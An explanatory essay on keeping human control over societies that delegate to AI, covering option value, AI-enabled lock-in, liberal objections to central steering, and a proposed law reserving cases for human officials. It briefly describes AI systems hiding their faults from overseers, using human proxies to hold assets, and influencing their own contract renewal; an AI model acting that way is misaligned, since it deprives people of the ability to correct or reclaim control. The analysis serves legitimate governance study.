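In this invented example, a country can permanently hand all its decisions to AI systems. There is a 70% chance that the systems would rule well, worth +10, and a 30% chance that they would rule badly, worth −10. Handing over now is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average, and refusing is worth 0.

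The country can also wait. Waiting subtracts 1 from the outcome's value, because people go without the possible benefits for a while, but it reveals how the systems would rule. If people then always choose correctly, they accept in the good case and refuse in the bad one, so the expected value of waiting is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 − 1 = 6. This is higher than the expected value of handing over now, even though the odds favoured handing over.

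People may misread what they learn, though, or choose badly despite understanding it. If they make the right choice with probability r and the opposite choice otherwise, waiting is worth

0.7 × 10r − 0.3 × 10(1 − r) − 1 = 10r − 4

| How often the later choice is right | Value of waiting | Compared with handing over now, worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 6 | Better |
| **90%** | 5 | Better |
| **80%** | 4 | Equal |
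| **60%** | 2 | Worse |
| **30%** | −1 | Worse, and also worse than refusing for good |

Waiting is better than handing over now only if people would later choose correctly more than 80% of the time. This threshold depends on the probability p that the systems would rule well. If p is at least 0.5, waiting is better when r, the probability that people later choose correctly, is greater than p + 0.1. Both kinds of mistake carry the same loss of 10, so we can compare the policies by how often each leads to the right choice. Handing over now is right with probability p, and the extra 0.1 accounts for the loss from waiting. If p were 0.5, people would need to choose correctly more than 60% of the time. If p were above 0.9, even perfect judgement later wouldn't justify waiting.

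The calculation also assumes that people learn something and can still refuse. If people learned nothing by waiting, or if the country had meanwhile become so dependent on the systems that it had to accept, waiting would be worth at most 3, the value of handing over now minus the loss from the delay. So the argument for keeping control holds only if people have a source of new knowledge and the means to act on it, and are likely to use both well.

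It may be harder to learn about AI rule than about a forest. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive over time whether or not anyone developed the land. People can learn a lot about AI systems by testing them, but some of the evidence about how AI would run a country might come only from letting it govern something. In that case, the best plan may be to let AI run one city under an arrangement that its residents can cancel. The city would have to keep enough trained staff to take over again, or the trial would become a permanent handover.

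The example also shows that someone who cares only about outcomes can treat the permanent loss of control as a real loss before anything goes wrong. A country that hands over control irreversibly immediately loses the option to refuse, which in the example is worth 3 before subtracting what the country loses by waiting. Similarly, someone who burns a lottery ticket before the draw has lost something even if the ticket wouldn't have won.

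The option to refuse AI rule has value only because people are uncertain whether the systems would rule well. If everyone knew they would, the option would be worth nothing. Option value therefore doesn't make control valuable in itself, and it gives no reason to object to a handover once the evidence is good enough.

### Would people use the option when they needed it?

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises a different use of the idea. Some people argue that humanity should prevent its own extinction even if it isn't sure its future will be good, because it can always decide to stop later but can't come back from extinction. The post replies that people in the worst futures probably wouldn't be able or willing to stop, since their world wouldn't be so terrible if they could reflect carefully and act together.

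The post quotes earlier writers who reached similar conclusions. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argued that most expected future harm comes from scenarios in which indifferent or malicious agents are in charge, and that such agents would choose worse than people can today. Lukas Gloor observed that leaving the decision to wise and altruistic descendants protects against disaster in the case where protection is least needed, because such people would already have avoided most bad futures. Anthony DiGiovanni added that civilisations around distant stars might be too far apart to coordinate.

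The same problem can arise in a handover to AI. Systems that would rule badly may also be the most likely to hide their faults, and people who rely on them for information may be the least able to notice. Suppose later deciders are right 95% of the time if the systems would rule well but only 20% of the time if they would rule badly. Waiting is then worth 6.65 − 2.4 − 1 = 3.25, which is less than handing over now. An average success rate measured mainly in cases where nothing is wrong can therefore make waiting look safer than it is.

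One commenter replied that the post's title is too broad, because the objection applies to preventing extinction and not to preserving options in general. This reply helps the control-based definition, whose supporters already agree with the objection's point that survival doesn't guarantee useful options. The objection is therefore partly a reason to protect steering capacity as well as survival.

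People who can steer may still not want to change course for the better. Another commenter expected that even careful, human-controlled futures might contain terrible things, such as harsh punishment of outsiders. They thought the option value argument works best when the person making it will also be the one choosing, and they didn't trust humanity to make the same choices. In the example, this general doubt about human judgement means a low r.

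Gloor thinks option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, though not overwhelmingly so, partly because future people will know more and partly because some risks will remain even after long reflection. That seems a reasonable view of control too. Later decision-makers only need to be sufficiently better informed than people today, and they could improve their chances by keeping independent sources of information about the AI systems they are judging.

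### How long could lock-in last?

Lock-in is a state of society that its members can no longer change, or can change only with extreme difficulty. In the past, even the most secure regimes eventually ended. Rulers died, their heirs wanted different things, and inventions or invasions disrupted their plans. If this pattern continued, hardly any loss of control would be permanent, and option value would be a weaker reason to treat such a loss as a failure.

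In the Forethought essay, MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove many of these sources of change. He compares history to a spinning roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it moves but always comes to rest. One of his mechanisms, which he takes from *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, works as follows:

- A dominant government trains a highly capable AI system to understand a constitution and to want to enforce it.
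- The government gives the system command of the police and army, or builds every police and military robot to obey the constitution.
- It stores copies of the system in many places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
- Whenever a newer system takes over some of the work, the government reloads the original to check that the newer one still has the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means. He also imagines Stalin copying his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. A later dictator who could design citizens' preferences might not need police, because there would be nobody to suppress.

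These arrangements need technology that doesn't exist, including a way to give AI systems goals that stay fixed for centuries. If developers can't do that reliably, a ruler's attempt at lock-in may fail, or the systems may entrench something the ruler never intended. Old constitutions also need interpretation. Even if James Madison could be asked what he meant by a free press, he would have to learn a lot before he could apply it to the internet. MacAskill isn't confident that the changes he describes will happen. He expects the variance in the future's possible value to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover.

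A regime doesn't need all this technology at the start. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", leaders who are secure for 10 years use the time to become secure for another 20, and then use those years to become secure for 40 more. He described the idea again in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025).

Suppose a regime has a 90% chance of extending its power each time it tries. If the first period lasts 10 years and each later one is twice as long as the one before, ten periods cover 10,230 years, and the regime has about a 35% chance of surviving them all. If every period lasted only 10 years, the regime would have to succeed 1,023 times in a row to last that long, and its chance would be practically zero. Very long lock-in is therefore plausible only if each period of power makes the next one longer or more secure. No historical regime has kept this up for long, so the claim depends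 on the new technology.

MacAskill also notes a difficulty with defining lock-in as something people can't change. An immortal dictator might be able to change the laws at any time but never do it. As in the country with twelve owners, whether that society is misaligned depends on whose steering counts. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid the difficulty by defining lock-in in terms of uncertainty. On their definition, a feature of society becomes locked in when far fewer long-run outcomes remain at all likely. That suits forecasting, but it would also count a custom as locked in if people kept it for ever because they liked it, even if they could drop it at any time.

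### When keeping control closes options

A society that can steer itself can also choose lock-in. One commenter on the forum post called this "option disvalue", because the power to choose includes the power to choose disastrously. MacAskill expects that many people who gain lasting power will try to keep it. Power helps them protect whatever they value, and giving it up might seem irresponsible if a fascist government could come next. The medieval church killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a rival Christian sect, to keep one set of beliefs in place, without any of the technology in MacAskill's scenarios.

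In the handover example, if later deciders would be right only 30% of the time, the country would do better to refuse permanently than to leave the decision to them. Removing an option can therefore make people safer if they would mostly misuse it. Eradicating smallpox removed the option of living with it, and hardly anyone regrets that. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill accepted that a society may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. One safeguard is to give such commitments an end date, so that people must deliberately renew them. In his later essay, he suggests that AI-enforced treaties could help countries avoid war and notes that they needn't last indefinitely.

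Delay can also close options. In the climate example from the OECD's guide, waiting for better science avoids unrecoverable spending, but the planet keeps warming in the meantime, which is also irreversible. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* argues that, in general, delay often reduces the benefits of an action and sometimes removes the chance to act at all.

If this risk is large enough, it reverses the answer in the handover example, even if the later deciders are never wrong. Suppose the offer disappears with probability w while the country waits, leaving it with 0. Waiting is then worth 6 − 7w, which is better than handing over now only if w is below about 29%. If the danger is instead that a rival will use the delay to impose a hostile system, worth −10, waiting is worth 6 − 17w and the limit falls to about 12%. Supporters of a quick handover therefore have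 a good argument if they can show that such a rival exists. But they also have a reason to exaggerate the threat, and a country that believed every such warning would never keep an option open for long.

### Telling temporary delegation from permanent loss

Option value, the value of keeping choices open, is a much stronger reason to avoid permanent loss of control than to avoid delegation that people can end. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar distinction. They describe a sequence in which people transfer authority to AI, then lose meaningful influence, and finally lose any realistic means of restoring it. Only the last step makes the disempowerment permanent. After delegation alone, people may still have the right to decide, something to replace the AI with, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

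An observer can check whether those three things exist, but also needs to know what happens if people do nothing. During the Second World War, the British parliament elected in 1935 repeatedly postponed the next election, but only by a year at a time. Without a new law, the old rules would have applied again. Voters removed Winston Churchill's government in the 1945 election. In AI contracts, the equivalent would be authority that lapses on a fixed date unless people renew it.

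A fixed date gives little protection if the delegate can influence the renewal. Roman dictators traditionally served for up to six months. Julius Caesar held the office for 11 days in 49 BC, then received it for a year, then for ten years, and finally for life. Romans could have called each of the early grants temporary. Assassins killed him weeks after he received the office for life, but removing him did not restore the republic. A hospital should worry about the same pattern if its AI system writes the report on whether to renew the system's contract.

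A rise in the cost of taking back control can also be a warning, as with the ports run by AI. If taking back control costs 2% of national income today and that cost grows by half every year, voters who would accept at most 10% lose the option in the fourth year.

No test can prove that a loss of control is permanent, because people who fail to regain it may succeed later. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up the last of Poland in 1795, and Polish uprisings in 1830 and 1863 failed. An observer in 1870 could reasonably have called the loss permanent, but Poland became independent again in 1918, after war and revolution had brought down the empires that ruled it. If MacAskill is right that advanced technology could protect regimes from such upheavals, people who lose control to AI would have less reason to expect to regain it.

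## Can a free, decentralised society keep the ability to steer itself?

In a liberal society, people choose their own work, beliefs and purchases, companies decide what to make, and nobody directs the whole. Liberals usually count this as an achievement. But under the control-based definition, a society is misaligned if its humans can't change its course. To change it, they would need many powers that liberals have long tried to keep from governments, such as the power to tell companies which decisions to leave to humans.

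Latent control would satisfy the definition, but liberals have reason to fear a government that could redirect everything, even while it does nothing.

### Hayek and Nozick

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known case against central direction in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). He argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on concerns particular times and places and is scattered among many people, such as a shipper who knows which steamers are sailing half empty. Hayek thought that no planner could collect all these facts in time. Prices let people respond to them anyway. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people all over the world use less of it without needing to know why. He later called the result a spontaneous order, a pattern that nobody designed and that arises, as a language does, from people following general rules.

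Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this argument, because it can record knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads and can process far more of it in one place. They model a company with N similar branches, of which headquarters can keep track of K. If AI can pass the branch managers' knowledge to headquarters, central ownership is sure to be more efficient when

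λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here λ is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the branches. α is the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that the manager could produce without headquarters. With 100 branches and an α of 0.2, λ must exceed about 2.4 if headquarters can track 50 branches, but only about 1.2 if it can track all 100.

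Something like this happened at Mrs. Fields Cookies in the 1980s, when headquarters used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to stay local, because AI may handle rare situations badly and people may insist on a human judge or doctor. But they think such cases will probably become a smaller part of the economy.

Their model is about efficiency within companies, and running a whole society is harder. Hayek also argued, in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), that a planner needs a single ranking of everyone's aims, which free people don't share. More computing power doesn't produce such a ranking. If AI made central planning practical, AI would presumably do most of the planning, so humans would gain steering capacity only if they could direct that AI.

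The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a different objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asks readers to imagine a society that distributes wealth in whatever way they think fair. A million people then each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up $250,000 richer. Everyone paid willingly, but the payments have changed the original distribution. The government could preserve that distribution only by forbidding such payments or repeatedly taking the money back.

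Power can shift in the same way. Over ten years, most adults in a country might choose to leave their savings, their shopping and their reading about politics to AI systems that do these things better. Nobody would have forced them, but by the end they may be unable to run the country without the systems. To make sure that a majority could always steer, the government would have to keep interfering with arrangements that people like, because a single intervention wouldn't be enough. That interference could still be justified, since many people accept taxes that limit inequality.

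Nozick accepted that property rights do not let anyone take over the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like. If a few companies came to own the only workable means of feeding or governing a country, even a strict libertarian would have some reason to restrict them.

### Why leaving people alone may not be enough

People's free choices are a poor guide to what they want when anyone who chooses differently loses out to competitors. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI systems' ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps. Each measure gives up some of the value that AI could produce, and the more value is given up, the more companies gain by evading the measure. If only some countries adopt the measures, the most powerful economies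 may end up being those whose people have the least power. Success would depend on international coordination, which is difficult without a central authority.

People also can't solve this simply by giving their own governments more power. A government that protects its citizens from AI-made culture by deciding what may circulate also gains influence over how its voters see the world. Kulveit and colleagues note that giving individuals more power over the government instead leaves it more exposed to whatever is shaping those individuals' opinions.

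Zvi Mowshowitz thinks all the known options look horrible, particularly to anyone who rejects collective steering on principle. He expects that controlling how people use AI would take far more intrusive rules than stopping companies from developing it. An AI system barred from owning assets could find a person to hold them for it. Human overseers would approve whatever they saw if they didn't understand the decisions and expected to lose their jobs for slowing things down. But he is equally sure that having no rules would go badly for humans. As a last resort, he would ask AI systems to work out a solution, provided that they reliably do what people want and nobody has already done something irreversible.

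The economist Tyler Cowen was more hopeful about decentralisation after reading the same paper. He pointed out that any individual would be helpless if the rest of society united against them, but this hardly ever happens. He expects AI systems in different countries to be just as bad at uniting against humans, and so to keep one another in check. Mowshowitz replied that gradual disempowerment doesn't require AI systems to unite. He observed that the checks and balances among humans don't keep monkeys alive. Cowen's argument gives reason to worry less about a coordinated AI takeover, but it gives no reason to expect that systems that check one another would leave humans with any influence.

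### What strong prevention would involve

Preventing some dangers might require much more control than any free society has accepted. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Nobody has yet drawn a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

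Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing dangerous acts, the world can't reliably solve its most serious coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true.

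To protect against every such danger, governments would need extremely effective policing and strong global governance. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI watches the recordings for suspicious activity and alerts officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that monitoring everyone would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Governments might have to build the system in advance, because a new danger could leave them only days to respond.

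He acknowledges that such a system could help despots prevent rebellions and help intolerant majorities police private life. A world government with a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way. In the worst case, people would protect civilisation from destruction but give up their ability to correct it. He doesn't judge whether the benefits would outweigh these risks.

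Gradual disempowerment probably doesn't call for total surveillance. Bostrom distinguishes dangers that one person could cause, such as by building a bomb at home, from those in which very many people each gain a little by doing something that is harmful in total, such as emitting carbon. Governments can usually manage the second type without such surveillance, because the harm builds up slowly, they can penalise people afterwards, and a few exceptions do little damage. The main difficulty is getting enough countries to agree. Handing decisions to AI is more like the second type, although penalties work only while someone still has the power to impose them.

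### Freedom on a fixed income

Liberals also have reason to worry about a society that nobody steers. In his interview with Wiblin, David Duvenaud argued that people easily tolerate one another's freedom when they create their own wealth, because one person's success needn't make anyone else poorer. If most people instead lived on a basic income paid out of AI profits, they would be competing for shares of a fixed sum. He compares them to baby birds cheeping for food. A neighbour's education or talent for public speaking would become a threat. The government would have to decide who gets what, which would give people a reason to argue that other ways of life deserved less.

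Duvenaud also expects governments to find protest harder to tolerate. They can put up with people blocking roads when most of the population has to be at work. He thinks a state would collapse if 30% or 40% of its people had nothing but free time and could protest as effectively as they can today, so he expects governments to restrict civil liberties.

Duvenaud concedes that the sum might not be fixed, since people could campaign together for a larger one. A simple rule could also prevent some of the conflict. Alaska pays nearly all its residents the same yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, so they don't have to prove that their way of life deserves it, although politicians still argue about the amount. But most Alaskans have other income, so the dividend is only a mild test of his argument. If he is right about people who have no other income, a government that left AI alone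 out of respect for freedom could make freedom much harder to sustain.

### How much control should anyone want?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the wish to control the future in his essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* (2024). Some people fear AI because they think even slightly different values, pursued with enough power, could produce a terrible future. In "An Even Deeper Atheism", Carlsmith points out that other humans have different values too. Anyone who took this fear to its limit would have reason to distrust nearly everyone and to want to control the future themselves.

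"Being Nicer than Clippy", whose title refers to an imaginary AI that wants to turn everything into paperclips, argues that human decency includes tolerance, cooperation and respect for other people's boundaries, as well as pursuing good outcomes. A person with these values won't treat everyone who disagrees with them as an obstacle.

People might reasonably want enough shared control to stop anyone, human or AI, from deciding the future for everybody, without wanting to decide it themselves. But this restraint doesn't protect them from rivals who lack it. A tolerant society still needs some way to stop a company or a government from using its freedom to take away everyone else's.

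### Proposals for having both

Hayek's solution was for people to steer the rules rather than the outcomes. For example, a parliament could make AI companies liable for the harm they cause and let everyone do as they like within that rule. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, he designed a separate chamber to make general rules. Its members would serve from the age of 45 to 60, and each age group would vote once, at 45, for representatives of its own age. One-fifteenth of the members would change every year, so voters would need eight years to replace a majority. That would protect the rules from brief swings in public opinion, but the rules could change much too slowly for AI unless sitting members changed their minds.

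Even a chamber that acted quickly would have to look at outcomes, because rules that seem neutral can produce a society that nobody can change. If the chamber amended the rules to prevent this, it would be steering outcomes indirectly. Hayek's distinction limits how a government may intervene, but doesn't determine when it should.

Another possibility is to give an institution the power to stop activities but not to direct them. Bostrom says his argument supports only a power to suppress activities that a very large supermajority strongly rejects. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested a similarly narrow power in 2025 as a fallback if making AI companies liable for harm proved too weak. Under his proposal, industrial-scale AI hardware would keep running only if three international bodies signed a permission every week. The permission would apply to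 all the hardware or none of it, so the bodies couldn't shut down only some countries' machines.

A power that can only block decisions is less useful to a would-be dictator, but it favours whatever is already happening. In seventeenth- and eighteenth-century Poland, a single member of parliament could end the session and cancel everything it had passed. This protected the nobility from a strong king, but it also blocked army and tax reforms while Poland's neighbours grew stronger. A veto would also be hard to use against gradual disempowerment, because most of the steps, such as faster tax refunds, are popular and a supermajority is unlikely to reject them.

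The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that managed shared resources without a central planner or a market. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she describes the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the common summer pasture as they could feed over the winter. She preferred many overlapping authorities to a single one. Applied to AI, this approach would let towns and regions automate to different degrees, learn from one another and preserve skills that others had lost.

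The successful communities Elinor Ostrom studied could usually tell who belonged, watch one another and punish cheating. It is harder for a town to see how much a foreign supplier has left to AI than for a villager to count a neighbour's cows. A town that limits AI may also lose business to the next one. Overlapping centres of decision-making are good at finding out what works and at surviving mistakes, but they still need a way to agree on limits that would put any one of them at a disadvantage if it acted alone.

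Buterin more broadly proposes making people harder to attack, so that they need less protection from a central authority. In "My Techno-Optimism" (2023), he recommends speeding up defensive technologies such as vaccines, air filters, secure software and tools for checking claims online. If these worked well enough, they could reduce the need for surveillance that Bostrom describes. They would help less against gradual disempowerment, in which people mostly aren't under attack and give up control because it's convenient.

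### Letting AI agents bargain

The most ambitious proposal would use negotiation in place of much of what governments do. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (Krier, 2025) starts from the economist Ronald Coase's idea that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute privately if bargaining cost little enough. Bargaining usually costs too much, so governments impose rules. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, thinks personal AI agents could make it cheap. If a child on a street had asthma, the family's agent could charge diesel lorries more to use that street, and a lorry's agent would either pay or take another route. Agents could also let ten thousand residents form a coalition against a factory almost instantly.

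He also tries to prevent people from demanding absurd prices. Someone who claimed that a house was worth 10 million dollars to block a development would have to pay tax on that value. For matters such as the character of a neighbourhood, people could vote through their agents with equal weight, regardless of wealth.

Krier would keep the state to enforce contracts, protect basic rights and forbid catastrophic risks that nobody should be able to buy permission for. He accepts that bargaining can't decide who starts with which rights, such as a right to make noise or a right to quiet, and that this starting allocation affects who ends up richer. He leaves such choices to existing law and democratic politics, though he considers today's political systems slow and dysfunctional and hopes that agents will improve them. His proposal therefore depends on collective steering and can't replace it.

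Bargaining could also lead people to give up their ability to steer society for very little money. Suppose a region of a million people could save £20 million a year by dismissing the last officials who know how to run its services without AI. Each resident's agent estimates that one region's loss of skills matters little and accepts £5, so the deal costs a one-off £5 million and everyone gains. If a hundred regions do the same, the country can no longer take back control of its services from AI, although no agent agreed to that. Future residents will also be affected, but they have no agents to bargain for them.

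How well the agents represent people would depend partly on who runs them. *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter on markets with AI agents, points out that much depends on whether agents operate within one platform or across several. A company that supplied the agents on both sides of a negotiation would greatly influence the price. One reader of Krier's essay added that some effort is useful because it shows how much people care. A march of 100,000 people impresses politicians partly because marching takes a day, so 100,000 automated complaints might not impress them.

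### A limit on automating public administration

Public administration is a good test because automating it has obvious benefits. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to offer governments lower costs, more consistent decisions and better services. They add that AI systems, if successfully controlled, don't build up independent power or challenge authority out of personal conviction, as human officials sometimes do. A government may like that AI systems won't challenge it, but its citizens should worry about losing this check on its power.

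In an invented country, officials decide 20 million cases a year about benefits, taxes and permits. AI could decide all of them, but parliament requires officials to decide a random fifth without first seeing the AI's answer. Hiding the answer is meant to prevent the empty approvals that Mowshowitz predicts, and random selection stops agencies from giving officials only the easy cases. If each official handles 1,000 cases a year, the country keeps 4,000 officials. To take back all the work, it would need 20,000, so each official would have to train four newcomers.

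If a human decision costs £50 and an AI decision £2, the law costs about £192 million a year, or about 0.05% of the budget of a government that spends £400 billion. Other countries would gain very little advantage by not adopting a similar law, so this country could probably act alone.

| Who | Power they would need | Power they could do without |
|---|---|---|
| **Parliament** | Setting and changing the share of human decisions | Deciding individual cases |
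| **Officials** | Disagreeing with the AI without risking their jobs | Making policy |
| **Courts and auditors** | Inspecting records and halting unlawful automation | Running the agencies |
| **Regions** | Keeping more human decisions than the law requires | Going below the minimum |
| **Citizens** | Appealing to a person and voting out the government | Approving every decision |

The law combines several of the proposals. Parliament sets a general rule, courts can stop an agency without directing it, and regions can experiment as long as they meet the minimum. Citizens could use AI agents to prepare their appeals. Krier wants governments to automate auditing and dispute resolution, partly to make corruption harder, and the law allows this. It doesn't require anyone to watch private citizens or tell companies what to produce.

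Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why courts need their own power to intervene. From 2016, the government used fairly simple software to calculate welfare debts from people's average annual income, with much less checking by staff than before. The government wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people. Officials and outside critics raised doubts early on, but the government abandoned the method only in late 2019, when it faced a court case that it later conceded.

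The invented law still has weaknesses. Officials might secretly ask a chatbot what to decide, and so lose the skills the law is supposed to preserve. A government that preferred obedient software could also use its majority to repeal the law. Requiring a two-thirds majority for repeal would make this harder, but it would also make it harder for Parliament to correct the one-fifth share if that turned out to be wrong.

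Hayek and Nozick would have little reason to object to such a law, because it restricts the government and leaves private citizens free. A similar law for companies would be much harder to defend, because it would tell adults whom they may hire and require inspectors in ordinary offices. It would also be harder to sustain, because customers can leave a company for a cheaper foreign rival but can't switch to another country's tax office. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that people who lose economic influence will also lose political influence, protecting 4,000 officials won't be enough. The country would have to limit private automation too, probably together with other countries, and liberals would have to decide how much freedom of contract they were willing to give up to keep society's ability to steer itself.
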